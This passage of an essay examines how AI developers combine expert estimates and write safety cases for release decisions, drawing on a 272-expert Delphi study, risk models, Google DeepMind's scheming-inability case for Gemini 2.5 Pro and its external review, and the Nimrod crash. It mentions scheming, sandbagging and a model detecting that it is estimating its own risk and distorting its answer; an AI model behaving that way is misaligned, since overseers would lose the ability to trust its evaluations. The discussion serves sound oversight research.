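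The way this method combines opinions is unusually transparent. The experts accept the formula before anyone knows whom it will favour, and anyone who has their answers can repeat the calculation. An AI company would find it harder to write good calibration questions. A panel estimating how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen could first predict the results of laboratory trials expected within weeks. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions had no distinctive view of catastrophic risks, so such a test might not show whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

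### What 272 experts said about AI

The largest exercise of this sort on AI risks used the Delphi method. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked or published on AI's harms. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to 2030. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual and once assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

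The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, other people's anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary of the comments. They could then revise their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21 per cent. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the panel's estimates for these two fell to 12 per cent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The experts thought governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public were most exposed to them.

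"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The researchers raised the financial limit from $10 billion after people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than that every year. It would also be wrong to combine the percentages as if the risks were independent. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they never asked about the combined chance.

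The panel was also unbalanced. Among those who named their type of employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government. Among those who gave a region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America and only two people were from Africa. More company staff would have brought knowledge of unreleased models, but also a stake in the answer. Many participants had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they specialised in, so the estimates may well be too high. Some estimates also came from few people, with at most 34 experts rating environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent despite pragmatic efforts.

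On responsibility and exposure, the researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the middle answer on a five-point scale. They also required a minimum share of answers to match the middle one exactly, but they give this share as more than 60 per cent in the main text and more than 50 per cent in the supplement. They have published their data, so readers can check which ratings qualified. They did not look for a consensus on the chance of catastrophe, where the experts disagreed sharply.

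### Putting expert estimates into a risk model

A company deciding about one model needs to know how much that model would add to the danger, and an average view of AI in general is little help with that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes attempts to find this out by splitting a danger into smaller questions.

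Malcolm Murray and colleagues developed an approach in which an analyst first picks a scenario, such as criminals attacking small firms with ransomware. The analyst uses past incidents to estimate what would happen without AI help: how many groups might try it, how often, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a success would do. Experts then look at the AI model's test results and estimate how much its help would change each figure.

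Suppose that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. The expected damage is $60 million a year. If experts think the AI model would double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage rises to $180 million. These figures are invented, and a real estimate would use ranges instead of single numbers, but someone who doubts the result can see which figure to question.

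The main difficulty is finding suitable experts. Workshop participants said that useful estimates need people who understand both the hazard and how AI is developing, and that such people are very rare. A virologist may know where most beginners fail when making a pathogen without knowing how much a chatbot would help them, while an AI engineer may understand the chatbot but not the biology. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find, but nobody yet knows whether they can estimate how much an AI with a given test score would help an attacker at a particular step.

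Most current models also treat the steps as independent. If an attacker must get past two obstacles and has a 10 per cent chance at each, an analyst using such a model will report a 1 per cent chance of success. But an AI good enough to beat one obstacle is probably good enough to beat the other, so the true figure could be close to 10 per cent. Allowing for these relationships quickly becomes laborious, since a model with ten uncertain figures has 45 pairs that might be related.

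Nobody can check the results for catastrophes against history. Jackson and colleagues think the models can still be useful for comparing precautions, since two models may disagree widely about the damage but still agree on which safeguard would prevent most of it. They also suspect that developers turn to experts partly because the tests are poor, and that relying too much on experts shifts the uncertainty into the experts' judgement without reducing it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the proper uses and limits of expert estimates for frontier AI remain underexplored, and that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

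### Simulated experts and machine forecasters

If human experts are scarce, a company can ask a language model to play their role. Murray and colleagues tried this alongside real experts. An analyst tells the model to answer as a particular kind of expert, such as a malware specialist, gives it the test results, and collects its estimates in the same way as a person's. The model can produce hundreds of answers in an afternoon.

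Jackson and colleagues report some promising results, including simulated estimates that correlated closely with human ones. Other work found that simulated estimates varied between language models and leaned towards situations common in the training data. In cybersecurity, simulated experts gave coherent and plausible answers, but nobody has shown that these were accurate, and human experts disagree too much to serve as a standard.

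A panel of simulated experts also provides far fewer independent judgements than its size suggests. Twenty personas from the same language model share its training and therefore most of its mistakes, so their *ρ* in the formula for averages is likely to be high. Using models from several companies would be better, though these learn from much of the same text. A more worrying problem is that the model making the estimate may be similar to the one being assessed, or even the same one. A model that can detect safety tests might also detect that it is estimating its own risk, and distort its answer.

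AI systems have nevertheless become very good at forecasting events whose outcomes people can check. The near-tie between professionals and bots that Wilson reported came from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, where the professionals had led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025. Both sides were teams, so the contest compared two combined forecasts. A company could now reasonably ask such bots how likely it is that outsiders will get round a new model's safeguards within a month of release. The near-tie is much weaker evidence about their estimates of an unprecedented disaster, because neither the bots nor the professionals have a record of forecasting one.

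### A number without an argument

Suppose one expert puts the chance that criminals will get a model to help with a serious attack at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 59 per cent. The average is 30 per cent, which neither expert believes. They may disagree about a single fact, such as whether a certain filter works in languages other than English, which a tester could settle in a day. A director who sees only the average won't know that the experts disagree or that a test could resolve it.

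Saeri and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with one of their 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems themselves. Experts gave it low ratings, but their written comments showed that some had understood the question as being about harm to AI and others as being about harm to people. The low ratings therefore did not necessarily mean that experts thought the risk unimportant. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

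Voting can go wrong in a stranger way, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Imagine a committee of three that should release a model only if its tests were sound and its safeguards are adequate:

| | Tests sound? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

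Every member is consistent, yet the committee votes two to one against releasing the model even though a two-to-one majority thinks each condition for release has been met. If the chair had asked for votes on the two conditions instead, the same three people would have released it. The company could not publish a coherent reason for the refusal, because the two members who opposed release doubt different conditions. One of them may also have found a real fault that the other members missed, and counting votes won't show which one.

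## Writing the argument down so that others can check it

If the committee member who doubted the safeguards had written down why, the other two could have checked whether she had found a real fault. She would have needed to record what she had examined and how sure she was, not just that the safeguards "look weak".

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide to this kind of writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He called the goal reasoning transparency. Readers of an analysis want to know how much to change their views because of it. Scientific papers often make that hard to judge, because many authors say little about how confident they are in each claim.

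### Saying what each claim rests on

Muehlhauser asks writers to open with their main conclusions and to link each one to the part of the document that supports it. They should say which considerations matter most, since a reader given forty pieces of evidence can't otherwise tell which three the conclusion depends on. They should also say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. The support might be a study they read closely and feel able to judge, one they only skimmed, the opinion of an expert they can't assess, or a vague impression from conversations.

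In his own report on treatments for insomnia, he wrote that he was 70 per cent confident he had missed fewer than five systematic reviews of a certain kind, which somebody could check. He also guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and warned that such figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten.

A safety researcher who followed this advice might write that she is 85 per cent sure a new model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. She might say that her confidence rests mostly on a laboratory trial whose data she went through herself, that she only skimmed a second set of tests, and that she is taking a colleague's word that the filters work in other languages. She might add that some of the model's answers made her uneasy and that she can't explain why. A director who reads this knows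 to ring the colleague about the filters. Muehlhauser thinks a writer who can't give much of the reasoning for a view should say so, which lets experts include tacit knowledge without inventing reasons for it.

All this takes time. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a malaria charity review with 125 endnotes by GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public. He thinks most analysts would not find that much detail worth the effort. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* concludes that the organisation should not try to explain every decision fully enough for outsiders to understand and criticise it. GiveWell needs to, because its openness is a main reason to follow its recommendations. An AI company makes its own decisions, as a foundation does, but strangers may suffer if it gets one wrong, so it has less excuse for explaining its decisions in little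 detail.

### The parts of a safety case

Muehlhauser's advice suits ordinary prose, but a safety case also has a fixed structure, which engineers often divide into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how these parts fit together with an invented example, in which a company claims that it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The company splits this into smaller claims about how fast its monitoring spots the attack, how fast staff revise the safety case, and how fast they can carry out an emergency shutdown.

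Even if all the smaller claims are true, the whole process could take longer than seven days, because staff might lose time between steps. The company therefore has to state its assumption that there are no such delays. The structure rests on evidence, such as a successful shutdown drill. The drill supports the claim only if it resembled a real emergency, so the company has to write that assumption down too.

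A reviewer then looks for defeaters, the field's name for reasons to doubt some part of the case. She might find evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. A defeater can be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is unreliable, or that the evidence does not support the claim even if it is reliable. The company must answer the defeater, change the system, or record it as a remaining risk that somebody has to accept.

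A company that writes its argument down still relies on expert judgement. In another part of the example, the company starts from the claim that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection, and concludes that a new type of attack carried out with AI would not do so either. Someone who understands cyberattacks has to judge whether future attacks will resemble past ones, because logic can't settle that. Writing the step down lets a reader find this judgement and see how much depends on it.

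### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A team of outsiders later took the case apart in Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. (Stephen Barrett led both this review and the 2025 work on confidence.) As they describe it, DeepMind argued roughly like this:

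1. Ordinary oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company.
2. A scheming model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running.
3. In tests on stand-in tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities.
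4. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, whatever its aims.

A scheming model would need both abilities, so DeepMind only had to show that Gemini lacked one of them. DeepMind therefore didn't need to prove that Gemini's aims were good, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

For three months, the six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case, with very little contact with DeepMind. They tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the authors' natural bias in the other direction. They found the argument easy to follow and the tests thoughtful. They praised DeepMind for publishing the tests and found the company unusually open about some of the weaknesses in its case.

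But the reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion. It said the case covered internal deployment but did not explain whether that meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim was about the model alone or a system with tools and long-term memory. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind wrote that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but in the summary only that it was "almost certainly incapable" of it.

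The reviewers' most important objection was to the step about employees. DeepMind described its support for this step as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counterexamples in which an ordinary change got past ordinary checks without anyone being stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

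These examples weaken DeepMind's argument without refuting it. The Knight Capital loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both accidents happened at companies whose checks may have been worse than Google's. Still, if one bad change can accidentally cause billions of dollars of damage, a model with the right access might cause as much on purpose, even if it were less stealthy than the best humans.

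DeepMind supported its claim about situational awareness by citing "expert consensus" and two sources. The reviewers read both sources and thought they supported a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the main steps in the argument depended on an expert judgement, which outsiders could find and dispute because DeepMind had labelled it.

The reviewers also relied on their own judgement. They decided the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. One reason for the difference was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence in numbers, but left the numbers out of the main text because the underlying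 estimates were too subjective.

The reviewers never found out whether the case had played any part in the decision to release the model. They thought it might have supported the release or might have been only research. DeepMind's published summary of the model cites the case and reports that an experimental version had stayed below the company's alert threshold. The company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case's gaps are serious if the people who approved the release relied on it. Otherwise, outsiders still don't know why DeepMind released the model, even though they can read a detailed argument for its safety.

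DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months. The reviewers wanted to know what observation would invalidate the case sooner, since the company was trying hard to give its models abilities, such as planning and awareness of context, that would undermine the argument. The reviewers published in April 2026, long after the four months had passed.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

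Even a complete and well-reviewed case may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated what the risk would be if the argument were sound. To get the actual risk, a decision-maker has to add what might happen if it isn't. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument:

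P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* given *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed)

Suppose a company's safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. The directors think there is a 5 per cent chance that the case is flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 per cent:

P(*X*) = 0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000095 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.00051

That is about 1 in 2,000, or fifty times the figure in the case. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company ran more tests and reduced its own figure to 1 in a million, the total would hardly change. If it instead had the argument checked thoroughly enough to cut the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 1 in 9,000.

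The 5 per cent figure may be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Long arguments are especially prone to error. The argument in an influential paper on the safety of Brookhaven's collider had about 30 steps and put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

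A flaw in an argument may be in the theory, in how the theory is applied, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to have the force of four to eight megatons of TNT. They understood the basic physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb reached 15 megatons. Fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

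If an argument puts a risk at 1 in 100,000 and turns out to be flawed, the real risk could be much higher than stated but only slightly lower. With a stated risk of 30 per cent, it could also be much lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own revisions. In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion and they revise it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong to revise it, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

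The total depends heavily on the risk if the case is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest figure to estimate. In the company's example, putting it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 per cent would give a total of about 1 in 69,000, hardly worse than the case's own figure. For an AI model, the directors could start by asking how much harm the model would do if its main safeguard failed completely. Experts would still have to judge this, and they may disagree by a factor of a hundred.

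A company can further reduce the chance of a flaw by asking people who did not write the case to repeat the calculations, and by having one team argue that the system is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. It can also look for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, as physicists at CERN did when they added evidence from stars to the theory that tiny black holes evaporate.

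### How confident is 95 per cent?

The directors in the example had to guess the chance of a flaw, which they put at 5 per cent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues looked for a more systematic way to get such a figure. They compare a safety case to a weather forecast. A forecaster who has been wrong one time in twenty can say she is 95 per cent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. AI developers have no such record, so Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts.

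They used a small piece of the cyberattack example with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95 per cent confident in this piece, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in every component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. With only 95 per cent confidence in each, the confidence in the whole would be 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70 per cent. A full safety case has many more components. Confidence would hold up better in a case where several separate arguments supported the same claim, because if one failed, the others would still support it.

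Confidence of 95 per cent is not very high when the harm is a catastrophe. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit on risk at 1 in 10 million per year. If a flawed case meant a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to meet that limit, and nobody can be that sure of an argument about a frontier model.

The confidence assigned to each component also needs a source. Barrett and colleagues proposed having language models estimate it by playing the experts in a Delphi exercise. Anyone could then rerun the exercise and read the simulated experts' reasoning, which is harder with a panel of people. But simulated experts tend to share their mistakes, so a second run may repeat those of the first. The exercise therefore helps readers check where a number came from much more than whether it is right.

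People who work with safety cases mostly distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in a case. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach that Barrett's team used, say that the final figure means little by itself and should be used only for comparisons. A developer could reasonably use it to compare two versions of an argument, or to find the component that most needs work. But a chief executive who hears that a case is "95 per cent certain" will probably treat the figure as more than a basis for comparison.

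### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during in-flight refuelling. The aircraft had a safety case that listed this kind of fire as a hazard.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

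Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary, which is damning about all three. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fatal one, and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

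An inspector who checked only that the Nimrod had a safety case, and that an independent adviser had approved it, would have been satisfied, but reading BAE's reports would have given them a good chance of noticing how much was unfinished. After the crew died, the written record helped Haddon-Cave to trace the fatal hazard through the process and establish who had misjudged it.

Haddon-Cave found similar failings in other military safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to engineers, described documents padded to justify a consultant's invoice or to impress by their bulk. Some of the people who wrote them may never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether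 the argument was sound. Very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. A public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints years earlier.

Haddon-Cave also distrusted the diagrams engineers often use to set out a safety case. He had seen some that were yards long, and he thought people found "false comfort in complexity". Similarly, a director might find an AI company's safety case reassuring mainly because it is too intricate to follow.

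The Nimrod is a single, very bad example, and there is little evidence on how well safety cases work in general. Sujan (2016) notes that several industries accept them as a way to show that they are managing risk properly, but also cites studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee safety.

AI companies risk the same complacency. Staff who already believe the next model is safe, because the earlier ones caused no disaster, will look for an argument to support that belief. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how researchers think, and wants developers to focus on collecting evidence.

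### Proposals for reform

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly, but rename them "risk cases". Writers would then begin by asking what could go wrong, and would argue that the risks were under control rather than that the system was safe. He also wanted the cases to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the armed forces to write them with help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

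An AI company that writes its own safety case already follows part of his advice, because the employees who write it know the system well. But they also work for the company that wants to sell the system. Writing the case in-house helps when the writers would otherwise know too little, as many of the consultants did, but it doesn't change their incentives.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that most AI safety cases so far have started too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. Tests alone would not be enough for an aircraft engine. Engineers also rely on the decisions that other engineers made throughout its design to prevent accidents. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify the hazards first and to maintain the safety case from early development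 until they retire the model. A developer worried about chemical weapons might then change how it trains the model, and would record that decision in the case.

They think this would also answer much of Greenblatt's objection, since a developer who works this way has to collect evidence about risks throughout. That seems partly right. A case is harder to build backwards from its conclusion if its early versions were written before anyone knew how the tests would turn out. The Nimrod example also supports them, because work on its safety case began about thirty years after the aircraft entered service, when everyone had already made up their minds. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation before further reinforcement learning runs would at least get the argument written earlier. But a company that badly wants to release a model can also write an optimistic first draft.

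The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend a more direct remedy, which is for reviewers to write counter-cases, or structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough to justify deployment. They wrote three themselves, including one on why DeepMind should not have relied so heavily on human oversight. They also want developers to state which decision a case is meant to support and what would make the case invalid. A counter-case gives somebody the job of reaching the opposite conclusion, which a longer or better organised document does not, and QinetiQ would almost certainly have had to read the reports to write one about the Nimrod.

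Such a review would take time, which AI companies rarely allow. Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's work for one round of review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first suspecting that it had critical cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had given six full-time reviewers a finished safety case on the first day, they could have done the same amount of work in about three weeks, leaving the company about a week to respond.

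## How having to give reasons changes a judgement

Writing a safety case may change what its author thinks before a reviewer sees it. An engineer who knows she will have to defend her view may look harder at the evidence, or she may adopt whatever view is easiest to defend. Psychologists have seen both happen in experiments. Economists have studied a related problem, in which experts start to say what their audience expects.

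### Knowing in advance

In 1983 Philip Tetlock published an experiment in which people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. People who didn't have to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. People who were told this only after they had read the evidence were as biased as those who never had to explain.

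In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the many experiments that followed. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views and if the audience cares how they reached their own. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, since agreeing takes less effort than working the question out. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for reasons they were right.

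Expecting to be questioned can also make some errors worse. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who had to explain their predictions of students' grades were more influenced by irrelevant details about the students. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions", but not always for the better.

A safety researcher at an AI company often answers to executives who have already planned a launch, so she knows what they hope to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that put professionals from several advertising agencies in a similar position, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to answer for their views sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. An AI company could reduce this pressure by telling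 its testers, before they see any results, that they will have to defend their conclusions to someone with no responsibility for the launch.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An employer can judge people on how they reach a decision or on how it turns out. Psychologists have mostly recommended judging the method, because people judged only on results can become anxious and stick to a failing plan. But most of their experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which a good method reliably gives a good result. Forecasting world events is different, because careful forecasters are often wrong through bad luck.

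Researchers ran a longer test in the fourth year (August 2014 to June 2015) of the tournament that made Tetlock's superforecasters known. They recruited 1,850 people to forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. In the main experiment, they gave everyone the same training and randomly divided them into three groups.

The researchers judged one group only on accuracy, using the squared error of each probability. Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)<sup>2</sup> + (0 − 0.25)<sup>2</sup> = 0.125, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). They judged another group on method, giving marks for habits that accurate forecasters had shown in earlier years, such as updating often, and for how useful other people found each forecaster's written reasons. They judged the remaining group equally on accuracy and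 method.

| Judged on | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group judged on accuracy did best, and its lead grew over the season. The differences between individual forecasters were small, and on early questions they were almost absent. People judged on method also learned the outcome of each question, but they had less to gain from studying their mistakes.

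Forecasters who were judged on their explanations wrote the most persuasive ones. When readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, the new forecast was more accurate 85 per cent of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. So judging people on their explanations may make their own forecasts slightly worse than judging them on accuracy would, but it helps their readers more often. This matters at an AI company, where the people who test a model rarely make the final decision about it.

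A company could judge its staff on both when results arrive soon, as they would for predictions of how often outsiders will bypass a new safeguard in its first month. It can't do this for estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, because it would have almost no results to score.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, observe that politicians ask these agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed warnings. The agencies respond with symbolic changes instead of real ones. AI companies could easily make the same mistake with their safety teams. Executives will want fewer warnings if a team delays a launch and finds nothing, and more warnings after an accident.

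Tetlock and Mellers recommend measures of accuracy that separate how likely an event is from how much it matters. A tester who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a safeguard will fail should say 10 per cent, even if she thinks that is far too high a risk to accept. If she raises the figure to get the executives' attention, she makes it harder to learn how good her estimates are.

### Reasons for liking jam

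Analysing one's reasons may worsen a judgement even without a demanding audience. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked from good to bad. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second experiment, with 243 students choosing university courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

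Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to put into words. A student might write that a jam is chunky, although its chunkiness had little to do with her first reaction, and then rate it by how much she likes chunky jam. In a follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students chose a poster to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

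The jam experiment is weak evidence that people can think too much, although it became famous as proof of this. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to settle much. A related claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought, has done poorly when tested. An experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage from distraction.

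The students were also judging matters of taste, and probably few of them knew much about jam. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons does not distort experts' feelings in the same way. An expert usually has words for what she notices, so she is less likely to pick a reason just because it is easy to express.

The effect of giving reasons also depends on the kind of task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task, judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at an analytic one, estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. In two experiments by other researchers, people who had to justify some of their judgements became less confident in those judgements but no more or less accurate.

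Much of a safety team's work, such as estimating how many attacks a filter will miss, resembles the analytic task, and writing out the steps should help with it. But an experienced tester who reads what a model did and senses that something is wrong is relying on tacit knowledge, and she may talk herself out of a sound suspicion because she can't name the fault. She could record her verdict before she writes her reasons, so that she and her colleagues can see whether the writing changed it. Her manager should tell her beforehand that she will have to explain the verdict and that she is free to change it. Otherwise she may use her reasons to defend her first guess.

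### When others can see the advice

A tester whose advice becomes public also has her reputation to consider. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes seeing what an expert does from seeing the results. Investors in a fund, for instance, can see its yearly return without knowing which shares the manager bought. Prat showed mathematically that employers gain from seeing results, but that watching an expert's actions can lead her to ignore what she knows.

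His simplest example is abstract, but it applies to advice about AI models. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous and half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one, while a poor adviser always guesses. No adviser knows which kind she is, and each cares only about how likely her employer thinks she is to be good.

Suppose the adviser's employer never sees her advice and learns only whether it was right. He will think there is a 3/5 chance that she is good if she was right, and a 2/5 chance if she was wrong, so she does best by saying what she believes. Advisers who do this give the right advice on three-quarters of dangerous models and half of safe ones, or 5/8 of the time overall.

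Now suppose that he sees the advice too, and assumes that advisers say what they believe. He will draw these conclusions:

| Her advice | What the model turned out to be | Chance that she is good |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 2/3 |
| Dangerous | Safe | 1/2 |
| Safe | Dangerous | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 |

An adviser never looks worse for calling a model dangerous and sometimes looks better, so she will call it dangerous even when she believes it is safe. Once every adviser does this, their advice is right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about the models or the advisers.

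Advisers err towards alarm here only because good advisers are better than poor ones at spotting danger. If they were better only at recognising safe models, every adviser would call every model safe. Advisers will be honest if the good ones are good enough at both, which in this example means being right about at least three-quarters of safe models. The employer should then look at the advice, because looking won't make it less honest and he will learn more about which advisers are good.

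Prat also found that an adviser is more tempted to conform when results rarely come to light, because she is less likely to look foolish for ignoring what she knew. Release decisions have this problem because they give little feedback about the risk of catastrophe. Prat notes that the roughly thirty countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a decision until officials have carried it out.

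Safety researchers should be more honest than the advisers in Prat's model, because many of them care a great deal about what happens and they can give reasons for their advice. A researcher with an unpopular conclusion can show her ability by arguing for it well, while Prat's adviser can only say "safe" or "dangerous". The model is therefore a better argument against publishing how each person voted than against publishing a safety case.

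### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

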